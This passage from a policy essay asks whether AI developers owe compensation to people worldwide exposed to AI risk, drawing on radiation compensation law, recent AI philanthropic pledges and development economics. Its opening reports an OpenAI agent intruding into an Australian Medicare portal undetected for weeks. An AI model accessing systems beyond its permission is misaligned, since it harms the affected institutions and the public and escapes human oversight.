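OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had declined to attend. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email.

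The intrusion was not catastrophic. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The case is not evidence that AI will kill anyone, but it does show that people outside the developer's home country are also exposed to risks from frontier AI.

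Australia was also in a much better position than most countries. It has a cybersecurity agency and an AI Safety Institute, and its parliament could get a senior executive to fly across the Pacific and apologise, which Malawi's would probably have found harder. The Australian government is now considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. Even so, Australia had no say beforehand and spent twelve weeks unaware that anything had happened.

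### The reply that developers share the risk

Developers and shareholders can reply that they bear the same risk as everyone else. An AI developer would die in an extinction along with his neighbours, whereas a factory owner can avoid his own smoke by living upwind. The developer therefore has a reason to be careful that the factory owner lacks, and one might doubt that the risk is an externality.

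A developer shares the risk of extinction, which probably makes some developers more cautious, but his self-interest covers only a tiny part of the harm. A 1% chance of extinction implies 80 million expected deaths, and his own accounts for only 0.01 of a death. He could weigh the risk to himself, his family and his friends perfectly and still ignore nearly everyone he endangers.

He also chose to take the risk and receives something for it. A ship's captain who will get a large bonus for arriving early might take a shortcut through an ice field. If the ship sinks, he'll drown along with the passengers. The gamble might still be worth it to him, but the passengers didn't agree to it and won't get any of the bonus. Similarly, an AI researcher with $10 million in shares might accept a 1% chance of death that the girl in Azerbaijan, who owns no shares, would have no reason to accept.

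Competition can weaken the developer's caution further. If he expects a rival to build the same system anyway, he may think that resigning would cost him his salary but barely reduce his chance of dying.

Developers are less likely than the public to be harmed in smaller catastrophes. Most can afford good medical care, and they are likely to hear about a dangerous system first. OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion at least four weeks before Australia did.

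Some people profit from AI without having chosen to invest in it. A venture capitalist who buys a stake in an AI company knows what he is buying, but a teacher whose pension fund owns shares in Google's parent company may have no idea that she is an investor in frontier AI. Her gain might be a few hundred dollars, and it would be harsh to say she agreed to a risk of extinction for that. She could reasonably keep her claim to compensation, perhaps minus what she gains from the shares.

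Developers share the risk, which is good evidence that they are sincere when they say it is worth taking. But this does little to show that they owe nothing to people who neither chose the risk nor share in the profits.

### How a law can define the people exposed

Even if the companies accepted they owed something, someone would have to decide who counts as exposed. The United States faced this problem with radiation from its nuclear weapons programme. It conducted nearly 200 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1962, and tens of thousands of people worked in uranium mining and processing. Some of those who lived or worked nearby later developed cancer, but cancer has many causes, so a patient can rarely prove that a particular test made her ill.

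The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which Congress first passed in 1990, avoids this problem by not requiring proof of causation. The Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* explains that people qualify if they lived or worked in a listed place for a set period and later developed a listed illness. A "downwinder", the law's term for someone who lived near the tests, can qualify, for example, by spending a year in Utah between January 1951 and November 1962 and later developing a listed type of leukaemia. She receives a single payment of $100,000, or her survivors divide it if she has died.

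The Act treats other groups differently. Uranium workers generally need a year in a covered job and a lung or kidney disease from a separate list. People qualify if they spent at least two years in certain postcodes near contaminated waste from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They receive $50,000 or their unreimbursed medical expenses, whichever is greater. Their surviving spouses receive only $25,000.

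These rules are easy to administer because officials can check them against existing records, but they treat very similar people differently. Someone who spent eleven months in Utah in 1955 does not qualify through that stay, while someone who was there from June 30 through July 31, 1962, does. The later rule would be hard to explain to the person who stayed eleven months, though it may well have a scientific reason, since the government carried out several tests in Nevada in July 1962.

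The most serious mistake was that for decades the Act did not cover downwinders in New Mexico, where the world's first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place on 16 July 1945. They became eligible only when Congress expanded the Act in July 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). The period for New Mexico now starts in September 1944, so it includes the test. Many people who would have qualified had presumably died before the expansion.

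Nobody knows how many people the old boundary excluded. Tina Cordova, who founded a group for people affected by the test, told the Albuquerque Journal that the government had never assessed the damage. She expects tens of thousands of people in the state to qualify. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the whole expansion would cost $7.7 billion, which suggests one reason Congress might have preferred a narrower boundary.

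People still dispute where the boundary should be. A 2026 bill would add Guam, Colorado, Montana and the rest of Nevada and Arizona, and would let new groups petition for coverage, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Moylan (2026), who represents Guam in Congress. KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026) adds that the bill would give people 15 more years to apply. The current deadline is the end of 2027.

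A similar law for AI would need different criteria for different dangers. The risk of extinction reaches every place and makes nobody ill beforehand, so only the period of exposure could determine who qualifies. The class could be everyone alive on a certain date, or at any time between the start of dangerous AI development and the end of the danger. This avoids New Mexico's problem of a map drawn too narrowly, because eligibility would not depend on place. But it goes much further than the radiation law, which pays nothing to a person who lived downwind for years and stayed healthy.

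For a smaller disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, the American approach would work better. A fund could pay people who lived in an affected area during the outbreak and caught the disease, without requiring them to prove which laboratory their infection came from. The main difficulty would be proving they had been ill. The Justice Department asks applicants for medical records and proof of residence, which are hard to find in the United States after sixty years and may never have existed in much of the world. About 61 million people died in 2023, and countries reported a cause of death to the WHO for only about 21 million of them. The gaps are mostly in poorer countries.

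If the farmer's husband died in such a pandemic, she might have no document showing the cause. A fund that required one would pay a Californian victim's family and reject hers. The fund could avoid this by relaxing the illness test where records are poor and accepting any death in an affected district during the outbreak. Some families would then receive money for deaths unrelated to the disease, but the radiation law already pays for cancers that fallout may not have caused.

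## Who receives the profits and the pledged money

Paying the people exposed to AI risk would require knowing where the money from AI goes now. By default, it goes to shareholders, employees, suppliers and governments. Since October 2025, companies, founders and politicians have promised or proposed to redirect hundreds of billions of dollars, and in one case trillions.

### Where the profits go by default

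Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gives an unusually clear view of who owns a frontier developer. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4% (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Each of the seven co-founders had about 240 million shares before the listing and planned to sell about 3.4 million in it (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). At the offer price, each would receive about $280 million. Many of the 5,300 employees will become millionaires when they sell, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

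An investor can lose only the money he put in, while the farmer in Malawi could lose her life without having invested anything. Shareholders can still say that they earned their returns by risking their money. Someone who bought Anthropic shares when trading opened at $111.50 had lost about 21% by the end of the third day.

Governments take a share of the profits too. The United States taxes corporate profits at a federal rate of 21% and taxes employees and founders when they sell shares at a gain. That money helps pay for American schools, pensions and the military. Malawi can tax only what an AI company earns there, which is probably almost nothing.

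Developers pass much of the money on to the companies that supply their computers. Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Some suppliers also profit as shareholders, since Nvidia, Google, Broadcom and AMD all bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing.

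UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, traced where the price of such a computer goes in its *Trade and Development Report 2026*. It chose the Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a server system full of AI chips that is worth about $3.3 million, and could follow about $2.92 million of that value to particular activities and suppliers. News' *AI-driven profits concentrated at top despite widespread global AI adoption* (2026) gives the breakdown:

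- Profit took 68%, or about $2 million. The vast majority of it went to Nvidia, which designs the chips and pays other companies to make them.
- Workers who physically produced the system received 4.3%, or about $126,000.
- Other staff, such as managers and design engineers, received 9.9%, or about $289,000.

The silicon, copper and tin in the system were worth 0.2% of the sale price, or about $6,600. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka ekonomisinde aslan payı kimin?*, a Turkish account of the same analysis, explains that the profit figure is after corporate tax and that UNCTAD took the raw materials figure from other research.

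These numbers cover one very profitable product, so we can't infer much from them about who profits from the AI models that run on it. They suggest that a country can take part in the AI boom and earn hardly anything from it. Chile and Peru supply copper, and Malaysia and Mexico assemble servers, but the large profit margins are in chip design. UNCTAD says poorer countries will find it very hard to enter that business because of the huge capital requirements and geopolitical barriers.

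A country can also profit from AI without making anything. Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil money in thousands of companies and has owned a little over 1% of Nvidia in recent years. On that basis, the Norwegian public's share of the profit on one server might be worth $20,000, about three times the value of the silicon, copper and tin inside. The fund gives the wealthy Norwegian a small stake in AI, whether or not she chose it, while the farmer in Malawi has no such fund.

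Users also gain from AI, and their gains may well be worth more than the profits. But those gains do not appear in anyone's accounts, and no pledge redirects them.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation still controls it. When the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, according to The New Indian Express. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

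At the same time, the Foundation committed $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to "AI resilience", which roughly means protecting society against dangers from AI. It set no deadline for spending the money.

The Foundation has given away much less so far. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits. In 2026 it committed $1 billion to expand its grantmaking, Boston 25 News reports. That is 4% of the $25 billion and less than 1% of the value of its stake at the restructuring. The slow pace is understandable, since OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until 2027 and large stakes in unlisted companies are hard to sell. If the shares keep rising, waiting will also leave the Foundation with more to give.

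People disagree more sharply about what the Foundation gave up. Before the restructuring, OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and any profits above the caps would have gone to the Foundation. The restructuring replaced that right with ordinary shares, which amount to about 26% of the company. Critics object that if AI becomes as profitable as OpenAI has said it might, the Foundation has traded away nearly all of the extraordinary profits for that stake. Defenders reply that the stake is already valuable, while the old arrangement would have paid nothing until investors had made enormous gains.

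The Foundation's stake is probably the most secure part of the pledged money. American law requires a charity to use its assets for charitable purposes, so the Foundation could not give its shares back to OpenAI's investors. But the law lets its directors choose from a very wide range of causes, and the girl in Azerbaijan has no right to any part of the $25 billion. She might one day benefit from a cure that the Foundation paid for, though whether this could compensate her is disputed.

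### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. The company committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board can choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

The company's listing documents show that it has since contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price of $87.64, according to Canelakes. The baseline is reportedly the $83 offer price, so the board could make its first addition when the shares reach about $124.50. After that addition, the fund would own almost $150 billion of stock, about twice as much as now.

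Nobody outside Anthropic knows who will receive the money, and perhaps nobody inside does either. Anthropic suggests large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations", and gives job losses as an example of a problem that might need them. Payments for lost jobs would not compensate people for the risk of catastrophe. The terms would allow Anthropic to pay people in Azerbaijan or Malawi for the risk it imposes on them, but they don't require it to pay anyone.

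Much of the criticism concerns the fund's legal form. It is a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic. Unlike an ordinary American foundation, an LLC does not have to pay out about 5% of its assets each year or file public tax returns. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, says Anthropic would not have to give anything away and could even take all the money back. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused the company of trying to win public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

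The LLC form also offers flexibility, according to Katherina Rosqueta, who directs a centre for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, notes that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not. He thinks this puts the company in a "gray area" because it becomes less clear how the public benefits. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic can claim a tax deduction only when it passes shares on to a public charity.

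This flexibility matters a great deal for compensation. A charity exists to relieve need or serve some other public purpose, so it would struggle to justify compensating a rich Norwegian whom a company had put at risk. An LLC could pay her, so the legal form that lets Anthropic give nothing would also let it pay everyone it has exposed to risk, rich or poor.

The company's owners and trustees will decide which of these happens. Under the charter that came with the listing, a body owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The other four come from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees who choose their own successors. Zinner describes this arrangement in detail. It may well protect the company's mission from shareholders who want quick profits, but it gives people exposed to the risk no say over the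 fund.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public good alongside profit. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Although the status would help directors defend a large payment to outsiders against an angry shareholder, it would not help an outsider demand one.

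Another weakness of the fund is that its assets are Anthropic shares, which would probably collapse in value if one of Anthropic's systems caused a disaster. The fund would have the least money just when there were victims to pay, and because Anthropic owns the fund, Anthropic's creditors might have a claim on what was left. This is less of a problem for the payments that Bostrom and his co-authors propose, which people would receive if AI turned out well, because the shares would then presumably be worth a lot.

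### The founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion in total at the offer price. This is more than the Public Benefit Fund holds, but less certain. In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, as Canelakes reports. They cannot sell most of their remaining shares for up to a year after the listing.

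If they keep their promises, each founder will still have shares worth about $4 billion. The donations would be extraordinarily generous as philanthropy, but as repayment for risk they would have to be judged by what each founder owed and to whom, not by the share of his fortune he gave up.

Employees have pledged around $23 billion in stock. Anthropic matches these gifts, giving three shares for every one donated by longer-serving staff and one for every one donated by newer staff. At a share price of $95, the matches could add $53 billion. Much of the money will go into donor-advised funds. A donor who puts shares into such a fund gives them up permanently and then recommends charities, but there is no deadline for the charities to receive the money. The prospectus lists 4.6 million Anthropic shares that are held in donor-advised funds but whose votes Dario Amodei controls. He has presumably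 already given these shares away. They were worth about $400 million in late November, or a little under 2% of his holding.

Earlier industrialists varied in how much of their fortunes they gave away. Andrew Carnegie had given away most of his steel fortune, about $350 million, by the time he died, and the trust he left still makes grants. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his money in railways, gave comparatively little apart from the $1 million that founded a university. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, because they see both great promise and extreme danger in the technology.

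The farmer in Malawi may gain more from these donations than from any public scheme. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good and has long favoured global health. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, a funder in the same movement, raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected more money from AI. The philosopher Peter Singer told the Associated Press that this was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty, according to AsiaOne. A donor guided by effective altruism would help the farmer because a dollar does more good in Malawi than in California, and would stop if he found a better cause.

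Anthropic has also pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. The US Treasury Secretary says at least one of the company's co-founders will give to Trump Accounts, the American government's savings scheme for children. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomes Anthropic's plans but won't get too excited until he sees what it does.

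### Musk's shares for American children

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, answered Anthropic's announcement within a day. He recommended giving shares directly to the public and promised one of his own SpaceX shares to every child in America. In late November he doubled the offer to two shares per child, one from him and one from SpaceX. About 72 million children live in the United States, so at a share price of $127.44 the gift would be worth about $18.35 billion, as Business Standard's *Musk promises two SpaceX shares to every US child* reports. Each child would get about $255.

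Musk has said that the company's share will come in December 2026 and his own in June 2027, when he becomes free to transfer it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Elon Musk Vows To Donate Two SpaceX Shares To Every US Child* (2026). It is less clear how the shares will be delivered. SpaceX committed its share to every active Trump Account, and the White House had counted almost 70 million of these in October, so some children might need to open one. Musk made the wider promise, to every US child, in a post on X, and a child who never received the shares would probably have no way to enforce it.

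Musk would provide half of the gift by giving up about 1.1% of his 6.42 billion shares. SpaceX would issue new shares for the other half, which would slightly reduce the fraction of the company that each existing shareholder owns. Those shareholders include pension savers as well as billionaires.

Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, doubts that one share, then worth about $150, would help anyone. She calculated that Musk could save about $7 billion in tax if he made the original $10 billion gift through a charitable vehicle, according to Marketplace. If she is right, American taxpayers would in effect pay for most of it. The gift has also lost value as the share price fell, by about 13% between the first promise and the second, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Pledges 2 SpaceX Shares To Every Child In America*.

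Musk's defenders can argue that his promise is much clearer than Anthropic's. A parent can work out who gets the shares, how many and roughly when, without waiting for a board to choose charities. Musk argues that shares give people a stake in the future economy, and President Trump praised the idea. Michael Dell, whose company sells AI servers, and his wife Susan have already made a similar pledge of $6.25 billion to seed Trump Accounts for 25 million children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*.

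The clear rule also leaves out most of the people exposed to the risk. American children make up about 3% of the world's children. The girl in Azerbaijan is as exposed to a catastrophe from xAI's systems as a child in Texas, but she would get nothing. American adults would get nothing either.

### Proposals for a national fund

OpenAI has suggested that governments do something similar on a larger scale. In April 2026 it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to "every citizen" of the United States, whether or not they already own shares. Boston 25 News reports that Sam Altman has also talked to lawmakers from both parties about sharing equity in AI companies with the public. The fund is a policy proposal, not a gift from OpenAI, and it can't pay anyone until a government creates it and somebody puts assets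 into it.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half the stock of the leading AI companies, a stake worth about $7 trillion, and put it in a public fund that pays each American more than $1,000 a year. Paying about 340 million Americans would cost at least $340 billion a year, or just under 5% of the fund. That is a plausible long-run return on shares, though AI shares could easily do much worse.

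The bill is by far the largest of these schemes and the only one that would be compulsory, but it has no force unless Congress passes it. Opponents can object that it would take property from people who bought their shares in good faith. They can also object that investors would put less money into AI if they expected to lose half of it, though someone who fears a catastrophe might welcome that. Supporters can reply that the companies built their products on public research and everybody's writing, and that voluntary pledges let the people who owe the money decide how much to give.

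A national fund could also reduce the money available for the voluntary pledges. If the government acquired its half by having the companies issue new shares, the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 13%, and the stake of Anthropic's fund would halve too. Money that donors might have spent on malaria in Malawi would go to Americans instead.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. The donations were meant to benefit all of humanity. Companies would sign early, while nobody knew who would win the race and a promise about enormous profits seemed cheap. O'Keefe's co-authors included Dafoe and Flynn, who had worked with Bostrom on risk externalities.

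The size of the donation depends on a company's profits as a share of gross world product, which is the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates work like income tax brackets, so that each one applies only to the profits within its band. O'Keefe and his co-authors offer these as an illustration:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Donated from profits in this band |
|---|---|
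| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is about $120 trillion, a company owes nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit. A company that made $500 billion would donate 1% of the remaining $380 billion, or $3.8 billion. One that made $2.4 trillion, far more than any company ever has, would donate about $11 billion from the second band and $240 billion from the third, or a little over 10% of its profits.

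At today's scale, Anthropic's fund is more generous than these rates. The owner of 5% of a company's shares is entitled to 5% of any profits it distributes, however small. Under the Windfall Clause, a company would give a smaller fraction than that until its annual profits reached about $1.5 trillion, and a larger one after that. The clause would therefore do little for people who bear the risk before AI becomes hugely profitable, but it would do much more than a 5% stake if AI transformed the economy and one company took a large part of the proceeds.

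The clause would also bind a company more firmly than the newer pledges, because a court could in principle enforce it as a contract once the company had signed. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that American corporate law would let directors sign it, since a promise that wins goodwill from the public, employees and governments can serve the company's interests. Sceptics can reply that a company that owed $250 billion would have a strong incentive to move its profits into an affiliate that never signed, and that few courts could enforce the contract against a company that earned 2% of world output. No leading developer is known to have signed such a clause.

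O'Keefe and his co-authors want the money to benefit humanity broadly, and they discuss what would make a body that distributes it effective and legitimate, but they do not settle who should receive it. The money could go to everyone alive in equal shares, to the poorest, or to research that might help people born later. Signing the clause would fix how much a company had to give away, but the farmer in Malawi would still not know whether she would get any.

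### The schemes by recipient

The schemes with the clearest rules limit payment to people in the United States. Schemes that could pay people in other countries either let donors choose the causes or have not yet named recipients. None promises a payment to everyone exposed to the risk.

| Who receives | Scheme | Size | Legal form and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of one country | Musk's and SpaceX's shares for every child in America | About $18 billion | Public promise, with delivery unclear |
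| People of one country | OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund | Depends on the assets governments or companies put in | Policy proposal, binding on nobody |
| People of one country | Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | About $7 trillion in stock, paying over $1,000 a year to each American | Bill, compulsory if Congress passes it |
| Chosen causes | OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, with $25 billion committed to health and AI resilience | Nonprofit that must use its assets for charity but sets its own timetable |
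| Chosen causes | Anthropic employees' gifts and company matches | About $76 billion at $95 a share | Donors recommend charities, often through funds with no payout deadline |
| Everyone | None | None | None |
| Undecided | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, about $74 billion, with further 2% steps possible | LLC that Anthropic owns, with no duty to pay out |
| Undecided | Anthropic co-founders' pledges | About $112 billion at the offer price | Revocable statements of intent |
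| Undecided | Windfall Clause | Rises with profits as a share of world output | Contract, binding on a company that signs |

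## Whether access to AI, medical research or safety work can count as payment

No company or founder has promised money to everyone exposed to the risk, but the companies' defenders can argue that AI itself may be compensation enough. If it brings cheaper services, new medicines and faster growth to almost everyone, the farmer in Malawi might gain much more from it than from any fund.

### Two versions of the objection

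Someone who makes this objection might mean that the benefits cancel the farmer's claim, because a person who is better off overall hasn't lost anything. Or they might mean that the benefits compensate her, in which case the companies took on a debt when they exposed her to the risk and settle it as the benefits reach her.

Suppose a mining company stores explosives next to a woman's house without asking her, and there is a 1% chance that they will blow up and kill her. The mine also brings a railway to her town, which raises the value of her house by $50,000. She would have accepted the risk for $30,000.

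If the benefits she gets from the mine cancel her claim to compensation, the company owes her nothing, because she is $20,000 better off than she would have been without the mine. That meets Nozick's standard of full compensation but perhaps not market compensation, because if she could have refused to have explosives next door, she might also have bargained for some of the mine's profits.

The answer also depends on what the company could have done instead. If it could have kept the explosives in an empty quarry for an extra $5,000, the woman could have had the railway without the danger, so the railway does little to justify endangering her. Similarly, slower and more careful AI development might produce the same medicines a few years later at a much lower risk. The only benefit of the extra risk would then be getting the medicines those few years sooner.

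If AI could prevent a tenth of the world's deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million more deaths. But lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths, so on these numbers a delay of up to thirteen years would be worth it to achieve that reduction.

The company also has to consider each person separately. A tenant who lives next to the same explosives owns no house, and the railway may raise her rent. She is worse off even if the town as a whole is much richer.

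If benefits count as payment instead, the company owes the homeowner $30,000 until the railway opens. If the railway adds only $10,000 to the value of her house, the company still owes her $20,000. But it is odd to call the railway a payment, because the company built it to carry ore and would have built it even if the explosives had been perfectly safe. General economic growth isn't a payment for risk either, and neither are the services that AI companies sell. A chatbot subscriber may get far more out of the service than the $20 a month it costs her, but the company provides it in return for the $20.

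The objection that benefits cancel claims is therefore better, since it doesn't require anyone to have paid anything. It succeeds for the farmer if she is like the homeowner, but not if she is like the tenant.

### Whether the gains reach poor countries

*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026) gives a fairly pessimistic answer. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), an Argentine article about the paper, the economists divide work into three groups. AI makes some workers more valuable, such as managers and experts with good judgement. It can replace others, such as translators and routine programmers, and it makes less difference to low-skilled work. Developing countries have relatively few such managers and experts, and many people in manual, farming and informal jobs.

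If the supply of AI is limited, companies in rich countries will pay more for it because they can use it more productively. The price may then never fall far enough for companies in poor countries to use AI profitably, even if they have the technical means. An amount of AI that costs an American a few days' income could cost someone in a low-income country hundreds or thousands of days' income.

In about half of the scenarios that Björkegren and his co-authors simulated, AI widens the income gap between rich and developing countries by at least 40%. According to e15's Czech column *Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou* ("Inequality is not poverty..."), subsidies for computing power in poorer economies are extremely inefficient in the model, presumably because these economies have too few workers who could put it to good use. The gap would keep widening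 even if rich countries gave away 5% of their GDP every year. The only remedy that really works in the model is for knowledge, management practices and technology to spread faster from abroad.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects that these results come from peculiar assumptions rather than from data. According to e15, he points out that in the model AI makes legal services in Africa dramatically cheaper but does nothing for farming. This objection is serious because agriculture employs about 57% of workers in low-income countries and 3% in high-income ones, according to *AI won’t be the next leapfrog miracle*, an online essay that is itself pessimistic about growth. AI already helps to forecast rain, control irrigation and breed hardier crops, all of which would be worth more to the farmer in Malawi than a cheap lawyer. According to the column, Africans are also unlikely to have all the legal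 services they want soon, since most of them can't afford a lawyer today.

The assumption that AI will stay scarce is also debatable. Infobae notes that the price of AI at the level of GPT-3, a 2020 model, fell by a factor of 1,000 in three years, while the price of electricity took a century to fall as much. Poor countries could let rich ones pay for development and wait for prices to fall, but by then the rich countries would be using something better. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Björkegren himself accepts that people in poorer countries already use basic AI for health, farming, business and education. He worries more about advanced AI, which could do the work of experts rather than just retrieve what they know.

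e15's larger point is that a wider gap is compatible with absolute gains for the poor. Electricity is a good example. Between 1870 and 1990, GDP per person rose by about 775% in the United States and by only 60% in countries such as Chad and Ethiopia. The ratio between them grew more than fivefold, yet Chadians and Ethiopians still ended up richer. On the other hand, 60% over 120 years is about 0.4% a year, which would be a meagre reward for bearing a serious risk of death.

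For compensation, absolute gains matter more than the gap. The homeowner's claim against the mining company doesn't grow when the mine's owner becomes a billionaire. So the result about transfers is less discouraging than it sounds. If the United States alone gave away 5% of its GDP, that would be roughly $1.5 trillion a year, or more than $200 for each person in the developing world. This could compensate people for a good deal of risk even if it didn't narrow the gap.

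The gap might still matter indirectly. Basu argues in *Why a universal basic income is not enough* that economists can no longer care about poverty while ignoring inequality, because a few technology billionaires are gaining unprecedented political influence. If he is right, a wider gap could leave the farmer with even less control over how much risk the companies take.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of absolute gains. According to Cameroon Concord News' *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, the report estimates that AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in developing economies meaningfully more productive, not far below the 18.7% in rich ones.

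The Bank also estimates that AI could raise growth this decade from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and from 1.2% to 3.6% in high-income countries, according to Realtid's *Världsbanken*, a Swedish news article. After ten years at these rates, developing economies would be about 8% larger than without AI, and rich ones about 26% larger. People in rich countries would therefore benefit much more for bearing the same risk of extinction, though people in poor countries would also benefit.

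Other economists think whole countries could lose. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, model robots that replace only unskilled workers. The goods those workers make then become cheaper relative to everything else, and the GDP of a country that depends on selling them may fall permanently. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, add that such a country's government cannot fix this alone. A government can normally tax the people who gain from a new technology to help those who lose, but here many of the winners live abroad.

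Trade can also benefit a poor country. In *AI meets trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) find that countries that are slow to adopt AI can still gain from cheaper imports, but must adopt it to stay competitive. The farmer could therefore save money on imported goods but lose income from selling crops.

Even if Malawi gains, the farmer may not. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, estimate from usage data that AI already saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year. In developing economies, nearly all the value from using AI arises among a small group of professionals. An accountant in Lilongwe might be like the homeowner, and the farmer an hour's drive away like the tenant.

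Workers in rich countries may not gain much income either. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which AI makes GDP 32.4% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be, but workers' share of it falls from 60% to 45.2%. Workers' total income would then be almost the same as without AI. Tabarrok takes this as evidence that AI need not make workers poorer. But workers would also gain almost no income from the boom, so they would have to be compensated in some other way, such as through better health.

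AI could easily leave most people better off, and if it does, many of them will have a weak claim to compensation or none. But nobody has shown that the farmer will be better off, and an average gain for humanity would not cancel her claim.

### Deliberate sharing between countries

Governments and companies could try to make sure that the gains reach her. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out what they could share:

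- They could share the resources that developers use to build AI, such as computing power, data and skilled staff.
- They could share access to finished systems through applications, connections for other companies' software or models that anyone can download.
- They could share the financial proceeds through cash transfers, shares in AI companies or a global development fund.

Dennis and colleagues find that people who call for such sharing usually want to support growth in poorer countries, help those countries control their own technology, or advance geopolitical aims. Compensation for risk is not among these motives. The closest motive is a concern that workers who lose their jobs to automation should still gain from AI overall, which would compensate some people for job loss rather than for exposure to risk.

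Risk does come into the geopolitical motives for sharing AI's benefits, but there the benefits reward countries for helping to reduce risk rather than compensate them for bearing it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading AI countries could offer benefits to countries that agree to follow safety rules. This may be an excellent bargain, but a country that receives computing power in return for its cooperation has earned it, so its people could still ask for payment for whatever risk remained. A leading country could also threaten to withdraw the benefits to get its way in an unrelated dispute, which it would have no right to do if it owed them as payment for risk.

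Access to AI has other weaknesses as a form of payment. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China, Russia and Iran. About 1.7 billion people live in those countries, and human extinction would kill them too. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access to powerful systems could also help criminals and terrorists. A company that offered access as payment might therefore increase the risk it was compensating people for.

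Access may also be worth little to the people who get it. Imam and Temple (2026) argue in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends less on access than on their capacity to use new knowledge productively. More than two-thirds of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no dependable internet connection, according to the World Bank's release, so pupils there can't do much with a free chatbot.

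### Medical research

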